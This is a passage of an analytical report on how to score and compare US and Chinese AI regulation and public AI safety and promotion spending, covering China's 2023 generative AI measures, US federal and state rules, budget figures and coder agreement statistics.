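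Similar regional averages from the severity score and the simple count are weak reassurance that the two methods will agree when comparing two countries. Suppose both countries' laws cover the subject, but country A's allows corrections and removals while country B's allows imprisonment. A scores 4 and B scores 6 by severity, but A scores 3 and B scores 2 by a simple count. With only two countries, there are no others to average out this reversal.

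Among the AI-specific indices, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) fixes the main flaw in counting laws. Its criterion for binding AI rules explicitly includes administrative regulations and departmental rules, so China's ministry measures qualify. A separate criterion covers mandatory duties on general-purpose, generative or frontier models. But the same heading also includes national AI strategies and codes of ethics, which may not be binding. To score strictness, an analyst would use only the two criteria on binding rules.

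### When the top of the scale moves

*AI Regulation Map* (riadeane, 2026), by a software engineer in Chile, scores 196 countries from 1 to 5 and is updated monthly. A 5 represents the global frontier at the time of scoring, which the two or three most advanced jurisdictions set. As riadeane points out, a country's score can drop when those jurisdictions tighten their rules, even if the country has changed nothing.

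The same mechanism can produce false convergence. For example, a country's score might be 1 plus four times its share of the frontier. If the US rules are worth 3 units of strictness, the Chinese rules 6 and the frontier 8, the United States scores 2.5 and China 4, a gap of 1.5. If the European Union then pushes the frontier to 12, the scores fall to 2 and 3 and the gap shrinks to 1, although neither country has changed its laws. The map uses written definitions rather than this formula, but any scale whose top moves has the same weakness.

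A scale whose top moves is reasonable for a reader who wants to know who leads today, but measuring change over time requires fixed definitions. The map keeps every monthly snapshot, so a researcher could rescore the old ones against a single standard.

Two other features limit its use here. First, the headline index averages three dimensions: the status of regulation, the range of policy instruments and the level of enforcement. A country can raise its score for policy instruments by adding funding, which may be a form of acceleration. Second, Anthropic's model Claude does the research and scoring, and nobody has audited its work. Some month-to-month changes in the scores may therefore come from Claude finding different sources.

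### China's 2023 rules, clause by clause

China published draft rules for generative AI on 11 April 2023 and the final version, the Interim Measures, in July. Comparing the two is a good test of a scoring scheme because most of the draft's articles have a counterpart in the final text. The table uses translations from DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023) and AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

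| Subject (draft article / final article) | April draft | July measures | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope (2 / 2) | Research, development and use, and services to the public | Services to the public; research not offered to the public is exempt | Looser |
| Banned content (4 / 4) | Socialist values; a list of bans | Similar list, with national security and the nation's image added | About the same |
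| Accuracy of output (4 / 4) | Content must be true and accurate | Effective measures to increase accuracy and reliability | Looser |
| Security assessment and filing (6 / 17) | All providers, before launch | Services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people | Looser |
| Training data (7 / 7) | Provider must be able to ensure truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Effective measures to increase them | Looser |
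| Users' identity (9 / 9) | Real identity required | Service agreement required | Looser |
| Over-reliance and addiction (10 / 10) | Protection for all users | Protection for minors | Looser |
| Unlawful output (15 / 14) | Filter it, and prevent repeats within three months | Stop, remove and correct it promptly, and report it to the authorities | Mixed |
| Misuse by users (19 / 14) | Suspend or end service, even for unethical conduct | Graduated response to illegal activity, with records and a report | Mixed |
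| Services from abroad (none / 20) | No provision | Regulator can have technical measures taken against them | Stricter |
| Fines (20 / 21) | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan where other laws are silent | No fine of its own | Looser |

Seven of the eleven rows became looser and one became stricter, so the overall direction is toward looser rules. But this count gives the narrower protection against addiction the same weight as the change in who must file before launch.

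Coverage falls from 2 in the draft to 1 in the July text, because the July text exempts research that does not reach the public. The duties score falls from 2 to 1.5, because the duties on accuracy and training data are weaker and the other two are unchanged. Timing falls from 2 to 1. Penalties stay at 2, because the July measures dropped a fine that would matter little to a large company but kept the power to suspend its service, which would matter much more. The total leaves out enforcement, since nobody enforced the draft, and falls from 8 out of 8 to 5.5, or from 10 to 6.9 on the ten-point scale.

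The draft's coverage score depends on how one reads one sentence. In DigiChina's English translation, the draft applies to research and development and, separately, to public services. The Chinese sentence can also mean research, development or use to serve the public. On that reading, the draft scores only 1 for coverage and 8.8 overall, and the drop shrinks from 3.1 points to 1.9. The July exemption would then have clarified the scope without narrowing it much.

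A smaller problem is that translation can suggest changes that aren't in the Chinese. The English version from April refers to the "veracity" of training data and the one from July to its "truth", but both words translate the same Chinese term. The verb did change, from ensuring this quality to increasing it. A coder who works from two translators' texts should check every apparent change against the Chinese.

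A perfect 10 also overstates how strict the draft was. Singer and Sheehan call its standard for truth and accuracy effectively impossible to meet. A regulator with an impossible rule must either keep every product off the market or enforce the rule selectively, and it is unclear from the text which would have happened. The July measures may have been stricter in practice than their text suggests. Scoring only the measures leaves out the detailed technical requirements that standards bodies linked to the Cyberspace Administration wrote later, which Singer and Sheehan consider clearer for developers but still highly burdensome.

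The more basic objection is that the draft was never law. It fails the test of legal force, so it adds nothing to China's score, and the fall from 10 to 6.9 describes a proposal that softened before adoption. The law in force became stricter when the measures took effect on 15 August 2023, because companies then had new duties. China's AI rules therefore softened in 2023 if the baseline is the draft, but tightened if it is the earlier law.

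It is less clear how much the measures tightened the law. Sheehan notes that the 2022 rules on synthetic media already covered most generative AI, and that the April draft covered almost the same topics with more emphasis on text and training data. Adding the scores of the two regulations would count the shared duties twice. A better method is to take the highest score for each component among the rules in force, so that a new rule raises the national total only where it requires more than the earlier ones.

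Databases can obscure the difference between a draft and a law. AGORA has a separate record for the *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023), still listed as a proposal not yet enacted, although the final measures replaced it long ago. AGORA's record of the final text dates the proposal to July 2024 and the enactment to July 2023, which must be a mistake. Anyone who uses such fields to count pending proposals or calculate drafting times should check the dates by hand.

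### Scoring the revoked American order

Most of Biden's 2023 order fails the test of legal force because it directs federal agencies, not companies. Only the requirement that developers of the largest models report to the Commerce Department passes. It earns 1 point for coverage because it applies only above a computing threshold, and 0.5 for duties because it imposes one of the four, reporting to the government, at full strength. It earns 1 for timing because the reports cover training as well as finished models, and 0 for penalties because the order states none. The total is 2.5 out of 8, or 3.1 on the ten-point scale.

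The penalty score is debatable because the reporting duty rests on the Defense Production Act, which has its own criminal penalties. If the analyst counts those, the order scores 5.6. Either way, the score falls to 0 when Trump revokes the order on 20 January 2025.

Four months later, Trump signed the Take It Down Act on intimate images, which carries criminal penalties and requires platforms to remove reported images within 48 hours. It scores 4.4 on the same scheme.

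| Text | Coverage | Duties | Timing | Penalties | Score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, April 2023 draft (never in force) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| China, July 2023 measures | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 2 | 6.9 |
| US, Biden's order of October 2023 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 3.1 |
| US, after the revocation of January 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| US, Take It Down Act of May 2025 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 4.4 |

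Rules on catastrophic risk and rules on ordinary harms need separate scores. The reporting duty under Biden addressed catastrophic risk, while the new law addresses an ordinary, if serious, harm. Scored separately, federal rules on catastrophic risk fall from 3.1 under Biden to 0 at the end of 2025, and those on ordinary harms rise from 0 to 4.4. A combined score would rise from 3.1 to 4.4, implying that federal AI rules had become stricter overall, which few people who follow the subject would accept. The gap with China also needs to be measured separately for each category.

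Adding components also lets a high score on one make up for a zero on another. The Take It Down Act gets 2 of its 3.5 raw points from penalties and none from timing. Using the geometric mean, the fourth root of the components' product, would limit this effect, but it would also reduce both American texts to 0 because each has a zero on at least one component. Hung and colleagues had the same problem when they combined how often documents mention a risk with how deeply they treat it, and they set a floor of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a similar floor, the order scores 2.8, the Take It Down Act 3.3 and China's July measures 6.6, so the ranking stays the same but the gaps are smaller.

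### Enforcement and the filing figures

A binding rule requires little in practice if nobody enforces it. For China, the most convenient figure on enforcement is the number of generative AI filings, which rose from 64 in 2023 to 238 in 2024, the last year in Singer and Sheehan's series.

Part of the increase is because the measures applied for only four and a half months of 2023. The yearly total nearly quadrupled, but if all 64 of the 2023 filings fell in that period, the monthly rate rose by only about 40 per cent, from about 14 to about 20 in 2024.

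Even the corrected rate does not measure strictness. More filings could mean that regulators were catching services that had avoided the registry, that approval had become easier, or that companies had more to file. To tell these apart, an analyst would need the number of applications, the share refused, the time to approval and the number of services running without a filing. If applications held steady, more refusals would suggest tighter enforcement, and quicker approvals would suggest looser enforcement.

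The regulator's audits of how models answer politically sensitive questions are better evidence. They support a score of at least 1 for enforcement on political content, but they do not show whether the regulator enforces other duties, such as those on personal data or discrimination.

A scale can also favor governments that publicize their enforcement. The highest score on the AI Regulation Map's enforcement dimension requires routine audits and published penalties, so a government that punishes companies quietly will look lax. Prabhakar and colleagues observe that enforcement information in China is more public in some sectors than in others. They therefore mark an item "not scorable" when the evidence is inconclusive, exclude it from the average, and report the share of items scored. They give the lowest score only when a proper search supports the conclusion that what the item measures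 is absent.

China's July measures score 6.9 when enforcement is excluded from the score. When it is included, they score 5.5 if enforcement earns 0 points and 7.5 if it earns 2. That two-point range could hide a moderate change in the law, so an analyst should record the scores for the text and for enforcement in separate columns.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* has a simpler test that works for both countries. It checks whether an authority has opened an investigation or held a regulatory meeting about a specific AI product. One inquiry counts as much as a hundred, but unlike a count of filings, the test doesn't require the United States to have a registry.

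### State laws where federal law is thin

American states passed 150 AI-related laws in 2025, up from fewer than 10 in 2020, by Stanford HAI's count. California passed 20 of them. The count includes only laws whose final text contains the phrase "artificial intelligence", so it might omit a law on "automated decisions".

The total also combines laws that favor acceleration with laws that favor caution. Montana's Right to Compute Act mostly favors acceleration. It limits the state's power to restrict the private use of computing, including AI tools, although it also calls for operators of AI-controlled critical infrastructure to have risk policies. Texas passed a broad AI law only after removing most of the duties on private companies from the original proposal. Colorado postponed the main compliance dates of its 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination to mid-2026. Each of these counts as one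 law, just like California's law on frontier models.

A purely federal score leaves out the Californian law, SB 53. Schwab and colleagues note that it defines frontier models by a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations, the main threshold in Biden's order. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, which imposes disclosure and reporting duties, in September 2025, eight months after Trump revoked the order. A federal score for catastrophic risk stays at 0 from January 2025 on, while a score that includes California recovers much of the loss by the autumn. However, the duties differ from the order's, and a state now oversees them.

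Prabhakar and colleagues leave out subnational law unless the analyst declares a different scope beforehand. This choice can affect a country's standing. Whitford (2026) reports in *States help buoy US's ranking in global AI policy index* that state lawmaking may be keeping the United States in the middle of an annual ranking of democratic, rights-based AI policy.

An analyst who includes the states must decide how much weight to give each one. California has about 12 per cent of the American population, so weighting by population would reduce a Californian score of 4 to about 0.5 nationally. That seems too low for rules on frontier models, because several leading developers have their headquarters in California and a company is unlikely to write one safety protocol for California and another for Ohio. The strictest state's score is a better guide to what those companies face. Population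 is a fairer weight for rules on chatbots or hiring software, which a company can adapt to the user's location. With either method, the comparison should also include Chinese provincial and city rules, such as the local regulations on autonomous vehicles that Sheehan set aside.

### Bills and export controls

Pending bills score 0 because they bind nobody and few of them pass. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, so counting bills as laws would have inflated the total about eightfold.

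Expected laws are no safer to score, because they can be delayed. In 2023, Sheehan thought China would probably adopt a comprehensive national AI law in the coming years. Regulators then postponed the plan, and China still had no such law in August 2026, according to Prabhakar and colleagues.

Bills can still be worth listing separately, as early signs of direction. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* keeps them apart from rules in force, but groups them with passed laws that have not yet taken effect and with promotion acts that impose no duties. The three are better separated, because a passed law will bind companies once it takes effect unless someone intervenes, a bill will probably never bind them, and a promotion act belongs on the scale for acceleration.

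Export controls raise a different problem because they bind companies without limiting what American developers can train or release. American limits on selling advanced chips to China restrict a rival's access to hardware. They require firms to obtain licences before a sale and carry penalties, so a coder who looked only at those features would give them a high score. If they counted as caution, the United States could raise its safety score by tightening the controls while repealing every duty on its own laboratories.

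A rule should therefore count as cautious if it responds to the risks of AI by limiting what developers under that government's authority may build, release or do with it. Controls that fail this test belong in a separate category for restrictions on a rival. They can still be used to study how the two governments respond to each other, but changes in them do not affect the score for domestic rules.

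The choice of date also affects the score in that category. Prabhakar and colleagues record that the US government issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a broad set of export controls on advanced chips, and rescinded it in 2025 before it took effect. A dataset of adopted rules would show controls tightening and then loosening within months, while a dataset of rules in force would show no change. An analyst should state which kind of dataset the score uses.

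China has similar restrictions. Singer and Sheehan report that some DeepSeek employees have surrendered their passports and that leading AI researchers have been told to avoid travelling to the United States. Unlike the American chip controls, these measures apply to domestic developers, but their purpose is to keep sensitive knowledge from a competitor. Because they restrict researchers' travel rather than what their models may do, they shouldn't count toward the caution score either.

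## Comparing public spending on AI safety with spending on promotion

A government can also act on the risks of AI by paying for tests and research, which bind nobody and so add nothing to a stringency score. One way to compare this spending is the safety share, which divides spending on AI safety (S) by the sum of spending on AI safety and on AI promotion (P):

safety share = S / (S + P)

A government that spends $20 million on safety and $980 million on promotion has a safety share of 2 per cent.

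Safety's share of spending is easier to compare between countries than the amount spent, because amounts depend on the size of the economy and on the exchange rate. If China spent 2 billion yuan on safety and 98 billion on promotion, the total would be $14.3 billion at a market rate of 7 yuan to the dollar. At 3.5 yuan to the dollar, a rough allowance for lower Chinese prices, it would be $28.6 billion. The safety share would be 2 per cent in both cases, because the rate affects safety and promotion equally.

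This works only if one exchange rate suits both kinds of spending. If safety spending goes to Chinese researchers' pay and promotion spending goes to chips bought at world prices, an analyst could reasonably convert safety spending at 3.5 yuan to the dollar and promotion spending at 7. The share then rises to 3.9 per cent. Calculating the share in yuan avoids the problem, but it shows only how China divides its money, not how much work the money buys.

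### Share or amount

Safety's share of combined spending on safety and promotion rises only when safety spending grows by a larger percentage than promotion spending. For example, if safety spending doubles from $10 million to $20 million while promotion spending triples from $990 million to $2,970 million, safety's share falls from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent.

The amount spent on safety is the better indicator of caution here, because the government is funding twice as much work on risks. Safety's falling share shows that spending on promotion grew faster, which a separate scale for acceleration would already record. The share also has the same flaw as any single scale that combines caution and acceleration, because a government can raise it by cutting promotion without doing anything new on safety.

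Safety's share of public AI spending is a more useful measure than the amount if promotion itself creates risk, because safety spending that doubles while promotion triples may then not keep up with the risk. This argument is fairly strong for AI in hospitals or power grids, where each new system needs its own checks. It is weaker for frontier models, because a centre that tests the ten most capable models needs about the same staff whether its government spends $1 billion or $10 billion on promotion. An analyst should report both the inflation-adjusted amount, as a measure of caution, and the share, as a measure of the balance between safety and promotion.

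### The American figures

The broadest official total is in the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), an annual report from a White House body that coordinates research. The total covers core AI research and AI work within other categories, such as robotics and data management. The table shows amounts in millions of dollars by fiscal year, which starts in the preceding October.

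| Fiscal year | Type of figure | Core AI | AI in other categories | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Final budget authority | 2,237 | 1,674 | 3,911 |
| 2025 | Estimate based on enacted appropriations | 2,357 | 1,834 | 4,191 |
| 2026 | President's request | 1,834 | 989 | 2,823 |

The last row shows the amount requested for 2026, so the one-third drop in the total may not reflect actual spending. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding*, Congress gave all five agencies covered in the report more for 2026 than the president had requested. The National Science and Technology Council explains that agencies usually end up investing more in high-priority fields than they requested.

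The fall in core AI research funding is much smaller when the 2026 request is compared with the original 2025 request instead of the later 2025 estimate. Federal Budget IQ, which analyses federal spending, lists original 2025 requests totalling $1,641 million for the six largest funders. The later 2025 estimate for the same agencies was $2,096 million. Their 2026 request was $1,571 million, 25 per cent below the 2025 estimate but only 4 per cent below the 2025 request.

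The clearest figure for spending on safety alone is the budget of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. However, the 2026 figure is a maximum, since the statement accompanying that year's appropriations, quoted by Federal Budget IQ, reserves at least $55 million for NIST's AI work and "up to" $10 million of it for CAISI.

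The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) also pay for safety work. NSF has had a programme on safe learning-enabled systems, and DARPA has had one on defending AI against deception. The council's tables give only each agency's AI total, so they don't show spending on either programme. For core AI, NSF had $550 million in 2024 and $549 million in 2025, while DARPA had $322 million and $324 million. The 2026 requests were $412 million for NSF and $242 million for DARPA.

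NSF's newest figure is hard to add to that series. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) allots $655 million to AI, about a sixth of the agency's proposed discretionary budget. That is 59 per cent more than the 2026 request for core AI, but only 27 per cent more if the 2026 figure includes AI work in other categories. The second comparison is probably closer, because NSF's new AI heading covers research, education and infrastructure. The president requested this money while proposing to cut NSF's total budget by nearly 55 per cent. The House bill would cut it by 20 per cent, according to COSSA's *FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026).

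If CAISI is the only safety spending and everything else in the council's total is promotion, the American safety share was 0.26 per cent in 2024 and 0.24 per cent in 2025. These are minimum estimates, because the council's AI category includes research on making systems easier to interpret and control, under a security and resilience heading that has no separate figure. If 5 per cent of core AI research also counted as safety, the 2025 safety total would rise by $118 million and the share would be about 3 per cent. The estimate therefore depends far more on how much of this research counts as safety than on CAISI's budget.

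Mixing types of figure can also create a false trend. CAISI's $10 million for 2026 is 0.35 per cent of the total requested for that year, a share nearly 50 per cent higher than in 2025. Safety spending did not rise, but its share did because the requested total reflects cuts that the president had only proposed.

### Requests, appropriations and spending

In the United States, the president requests money, Congress appropriates it, and an agency then obligates it by making legal commitments such as contracts and salaries. The agency pays the bills later. Congress can also authorise a programme, which sets out what the programme may receive but provides no money.

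NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* gives two of these stages for the institute's AI work, in millions of dollars.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriations | 51.0 | 56.0 | 73.0 (requested) |
| Obligations | 38.2 | 70.0 (planned) | 73.0 (planned) |

Between 2025 and 2026, appropriations rose by 10 per cent and obligations by 83 per cent, mainly because NIST carried unspent money into 2026. Between 2026 and 2027, the requested appropriation rises by 30 per cent and planned obligations by only 4 per cent. An analyst could therefore date the main increase to 2026 using obligations or to 2027 using appropriations.

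Appropriations measure policy output better than obligations do, because they record what Congress decided. Obligations show whether the agency carried out that decision. A figure's label can make it unclear which of the two is being reported. For example, the National Science and Technology Council calls its 2024 figures "actual", but a footnote defines them as budget authority, which is permission to spend.

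Sources give at least four figures for CAISI's funding in 2027. NIST requests $27 million, which would add $16 million to a base of $11 million. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts the request at $28 million, probably because it includes an inflation adjustment of about $1 million for all of NIST's AI work. A bill that the House science committee advanced in June would authorise $20 million a year until 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, told a hearing that CAISI needs close to $100 million, FedScoop reports, although he had withdrawn an amendment to provide that much.

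None of these is an appropriation. The House spending bill gives NIST's laboratories $725 million, close to the $729 million requested, but Gates and Szakal do not show how much would go to AI. The temporary law funding the government runs out on 11 December 2026 and negotiations continue, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. A dataset compiled in early December should therefore end with the $10 million for 2026 and leave 2027 blank.

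Spending on promotion needs to be counted with the same care. The 2027 request includes $1.2 billion for AI at the Department of Energy, some of it for supercomputers (Government Executive, 2026). *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that the government made the pledge in July 2026, as the White House's senior science adviser, Michael Kratsios, faced questions in Congress about research cuts. Adding the pledge to the request could count some of the same money twice.

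### What China publishes

China publishes no official figure comparable to either the American total for AI research or CAISI's budget. Central ministries publish annual budgets, but the national accounting categories divide research by type, such as basic or applied, rather than by technology. The budgets therefore show how much a ministry plans to spend on applied research, but not how much of that is for AI, let alone AI safety.

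The National Natural Science Foundation of China, the main funder of basic research, gives more detail in its calls for proposals. One of its major research plans aims to develop AI methods that are both explainable and general. Explainable methods help people check a system, and general methods make it useful for more tasks, so the plan supports both caution and acceleration.

A call for proposals describes what the foundation is willing to fund before it awards any grants. The foundation does not publish a yearly total for AI safety, so to estimate annual spending on it from calls, an analyst would have to find the resulting awards, decide which ones concern safety, and spread each grant over the years it covers.

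The China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese institutions launched in February 2025 as a counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, appears to have no public budget. It is a network of existing universities and research institutes, so its members may pay for its work from their ordinary budgets. Entering zero would therefore be a mistake. It is better to leave the item unscored, as Prabhakar and colleagues do when evidence on enforcement is inconclusive.

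Data on promotion are also uneven. Stanford HAI's procurement data cover only the United States and Europe. It counts about $20.4 billion in American public contracts and grants for AI between 2013 and 2024, an average of $1.7 billion a year. That is less than half of what the council reports for 2024, but the two figures cover different periods and types of spending, so neither can be used to check the other.

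By 2025, China had 85 public or public-private AI supercomputers and North America had 41, according to Stanford HAI. That suggests strong public support for computing in China. But one machine can be many times larger than another, and the state may have paid for all of a machine or only a small part, so the count cannot replace promotion spending in the safety share.

### Investment funds and local money

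The largest Chinese figures are for state investment funds. A national AI fund registered in January 2025 with about 60 billion yuan, and the third phase of the national chip fund registered in 2024 with 344 billion yuan. In March 2025, officials announced a venture capital fund intended to attract 1 trillion yuan over 20 years, much of it from local governments and private investors.

These sums are not directly comparable as yearly spending. At 7 yuan to the dollar, the fund's 60 billion yuan is $8.6 billion, about twice the American federal total for AI research in 2025. If the fund invested this money evenly over ten years, it would spend $0.9 billion a year, about a fifth of the American total. The actual schedule could be quite different from investing it all in one year or evenly over ten.

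An equity stake also differs from a grant because the state receives shares it can later sell. Suppose a fund pays 100 million yuan for a stake that private investors would have bought for 80 million. The state has directed 100 million yuan toward AI, but only 20 million of that is a subsidy. An analyst can use either figure, as long as American investments are treated the same way. The US government took about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, largely in exchange for grants it had already awarded, so a dataset that records both the grants and the stake would count the money twice.

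Chinese provinces and cities run their own funds, build computing centres and give companies vouchers for computing time. Together they may spend more on AI than the central government. If most of that money promotes AI, a comparison that leaves it out overstates the share of China's public AI spending that goes to safety.

Including state, provincial and city spending risks double counting. If a national fund puts 2 billion yuan into a city fund worth 10 billion, adding the sizes of the two funds counts the 2 billion twice. American states also promote AI in ways that spending totals leave out, for instance by giving up tax revenue to attract data centres.

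### Spending with two purposes

Research on reliability can help a company sell its product and protect the people who use it. CAISI's budget similarly supports both promotion and safety. NIST says the extra $16 million will speed up innovation and secure American dominance over foreign competitors. Of this, $11 million would pay for rapid tests of models' capabilities, weaknesses and threats to national security. The other $5 million would pay for research and published evaluations intended to promote AI that "protects free speech and American values".

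The centre's general priorities are just as mixed. NIST (2026) listed five in a March presentation. The closest to safety is the secure deployment of American AI. The others are spreading AI through the economy, encouraging its adoption abroad, tracking competition with China and protecting American AI from adversaries.

Classifying spending by stated purpose would put most of CAISI's money under promotion, while classifying it by activity would put the testing under safety. Activity is the better rule, because classifying by purpose could show a collapse in American safety spending in 2025, when the centre dropped "safety" from its name, even if the staff went on running the same tests. CAISI's budget did not change with the name. Classifying by activity still takes some judgement, because CAISI also examines Chinese models, partly to protect users and partly to follow a rival's progress.

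Military spending is harder to classify because some of it is secret. DARPA and the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, account for 32 per cent of core federal AI research in 2025. The National Science and Technology Council also lists the National Security Agency and the intelligence agencies' research arm as participants in its programme, but reports no spending for either. China publishes a total for defence but no separate figure for AI.

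The safest course is to exclude military spending for both countries. This raises the minimum American share for 2025 from 0.24 to 0.30 per cent. It also excludes some safety work, such as DARPA's research on deception, so the result should be labelled "civilian".

### How one programme can reverse the trend

The invented figures below show how much the comparison can depend on a single programme. They are in millions of each country's own currency, and the reliability programme is American.

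| | US, year 1 | US, year 2 | China, year 1 | China, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly safety | 200 | 160 | 40 | 50 |
| Reliability programme | 40 | 160 | 0 | 0 |
| Clearly promotion | 3,760 | 3,680 | 1,960 | 2,450 |
| Safety share if the programme is promotion | 5% | 4% | 2% | 2% |
| Safety share if the programme is safety | 6% | 8% | 2% | 2% |

The analyst's classification of the programme changes the gap between the two shares even though neither government's spending changes. Counting the programme as promotion narrows the gap from 3 percentage points to 2, while counting it as safety widens the gap from 4 points to 6.

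Even if the programme is split, the trend depends on a guess about how much of it counts as safety. If that fraction is w, the American share is 5 + w per cent in the first year and 4 + 4w per cent in the second. The gap changes by 3w − 1 points, so it widens if more than a third of the programme counts as safety. For research on reliability, one quarter and one half would both be reasonable guesses, but the gap narrows under the first and widens under the second.

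In a real dataset, the zeros for China could mean either that it has no such programmes or that it has them inside a general research budget, where outsiders cannot see them. An analyst who reclassifies American programmes but not Chinese ones, because only the American documents are detailed enough, will record a difference in disclosure as a difference in policy.

### What yearly budgets could show

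If the yearly figures for both countries used the same definitions, an analyst could plot the gap in safety shares alongside each country's safety and promotion spending. That would show whether the gap had narrowed and which country's safety or promotion spending had changed. The analyst could then distinguish a gap that narrowed because Washington cut promotion from one that narrowed because Beijing funded more safety research. A few yearly figures could not establish that one government had influenced the other.

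Comparing the two countries' spending requires aligning their budget years. China's is the calendar year, while American fiscal 2025 ran from October 2024, when Biden was still president, to September 2025, so figures labelled 2025 overlap by only nine months.

Because dual-purpose programmes are hard to classify, each country needs a low estimate of its safety share that counts only clear safety work and a high estimate that also includes all dual-purpose programmes. A finding of convergence is sound only if the gap between the two countries narrows however the dual-purpose money is divided. This test is currently impossible because nobody outside the Chinese government can calculate either estimate for China.

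The United States could fill much of the gap in its own spending data by publishing one more table. The National Science and Technology Council already lists each agency's research on advanced wireless separately from the rest of its networking category, and it could do the same for research on the security and resilience of AI systems. NIST could report CAISI's obligations each year alongside its appropriation.

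China would have to disclose more. Its funds would need to publish what they pay out each year, to whom and on what terms, and local governments would need to separate their own money from central transfers. The members of the China AI Safety and Development Association could report what they spend on its work. For both countries, the most useful disclosure would be a yearly list of awards with titles, short descriptions and amounts, because outside researchers could then apply one definition of safety to both governments' projects.

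## Reading and hand-coding official documents

Many official AI documents, such as strategies, plans and opinions, set priorities for agencies and ministries but include no budget or penalties. Researchers compare these documents by coding them, which means sorting passages into defined categories by written rules and counting the passages in each.

To code documents by hand, researchers choose the texts, decide what unit to code, write a codebook, have two people code the same texts separately, and calculate how often the two agree. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) covers guidance on AI in schools from 35 states and Puerto Rico. Two of the researchers read three documents and drew up a list of topics. They then coded all 36 documents independently, using yes-or-no questions such as whether a document covers data privacy, and settled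 their disagreements by discussion.

Researchers should set the rule for choosing documents before they start reading, because otherwise they can pick texts that support the answer they expect. Even a rule that seems neutral can favour one country. For example, a rule that admits only documents mainly about AI would include the US AI Action Plan but leave out China's Five-Year Plan, which covers the whole economy.

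The unit that coders count also changes the result. The English text of China's July 2025 international plan, *Global AI Governance Action Plan (Full Text)* (Chinese Consulate General in Düsseldorf, 2025), has 13 numbered points, one of them on AI safety. If only that point counts as caution, caution makes up 8 per cent of the points but 17 per cent of the sentences, because the point contains 6 of the 36 sentences under the numbered headings.

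Coding whole documents avoids this problem but doesn't account for their length. Hawaii's school guidance is 2 pages long and Illinois's is 408, so a chapter on data privacy in Illinois's would count as much as a single mention in Hawaii's.

A codebook gives each code a definition, examples and a rule for doubtful cases. Coders need such a rule for the American plan of July 2025. In AGORA's copy of the text, the White House proposes research on the interpretability and control of AI, arguing that progress would let the United States use AI more fully in national security. As with CAISI's budget, the coder should classify the activity instead of the stated purpose, so this passage is coded as caution.

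### Agreement between coders

Two coders will often agree by luck, especially on yes-or-no questions. Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. *Beyond Feeling Better* (2026), a study of emotional-support conversations, gives the usual formula:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two coders decide whether each of 100 passages concerns catastrophic risk.

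| | Coder B: yes | Coder B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: yes | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Coder A: no | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The two coders agree on 35 + 45 = 80 of the 100 passages, so observed agreement is 0.8. If they had given the same numbers of yes and no answers at random, both would have said yes to 0.5 × 0.4 = 20 per cent of the passages and no to 0.5 × 0.6 = 30 per cent. Chance agreement is therefore 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, and kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

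On the widely used Landis and Koch scale, which *Evaluating PDPL Compliance in E-Commerce Websites* (2026) applies to privacy policies, kappa values from 0.61 to 0.80 count as "substantial" agreement. Memon and colleagues agreed on 86.3 per cent of their answers and had a kappa of 0.73, which implies that they would have agreed on about 49 per cent by chance. In *From Vision to Validation* (2025), two researchers coding the national AI strategies of the Gulf states reached a kappa above 0.79.

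Kappa can be low even when coders rarely disagree. If each coder says yes to 90 of the 100 passages, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If they agree on 90 passages, kappa is then only 0.44, lower than in the first example. When nearly every passage gets the same answer, agreement gives little evidence that the coders can tell the cases apart.

Broad categories tend to raise kappa. In *Beyond Feeling Better*, the average kappa between AI coders was 0.63 with ten categories and 0.72 when the researchers merged the same labels into three. So a good kappa for a broad "risk" category doesn't show that coders can distinguish catastrophic risk from political content. A reported kappa may also cover only some of the documents. In *AI Watermarking* (2026), two researchers reached a kappa of 0.86 with a 56-code codebook, then coded the remaining policy documents independently.

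Coders can also make the same mistake, which kappa counts as agreement. After Memon and colleagues settled their disagreements, they used a language model to look for errors. It flagged 145 of 1,080 entries, and the researchers accepted its answer for 60, or 5.6 per cent of all entries. At the same error rate, a US–China study with 20 codes for each country at two dates would have four or five wrong entries out of 80, which could create or hide a small change in overlap.

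When different people code the American and Chinese documents, differences between the coders can look like differences between the governments. The two coders reading the English texts might agree with each other, as might the two reading the Chinese texts, but the second pair might apply the label "risk" more freely. Bilingual coders can check for this by coding a sample from both countries. They should also code old and new documents in mixed order, so that a gradual change in their own standards does not look like a change in policy.

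### Overlap in 44 documents

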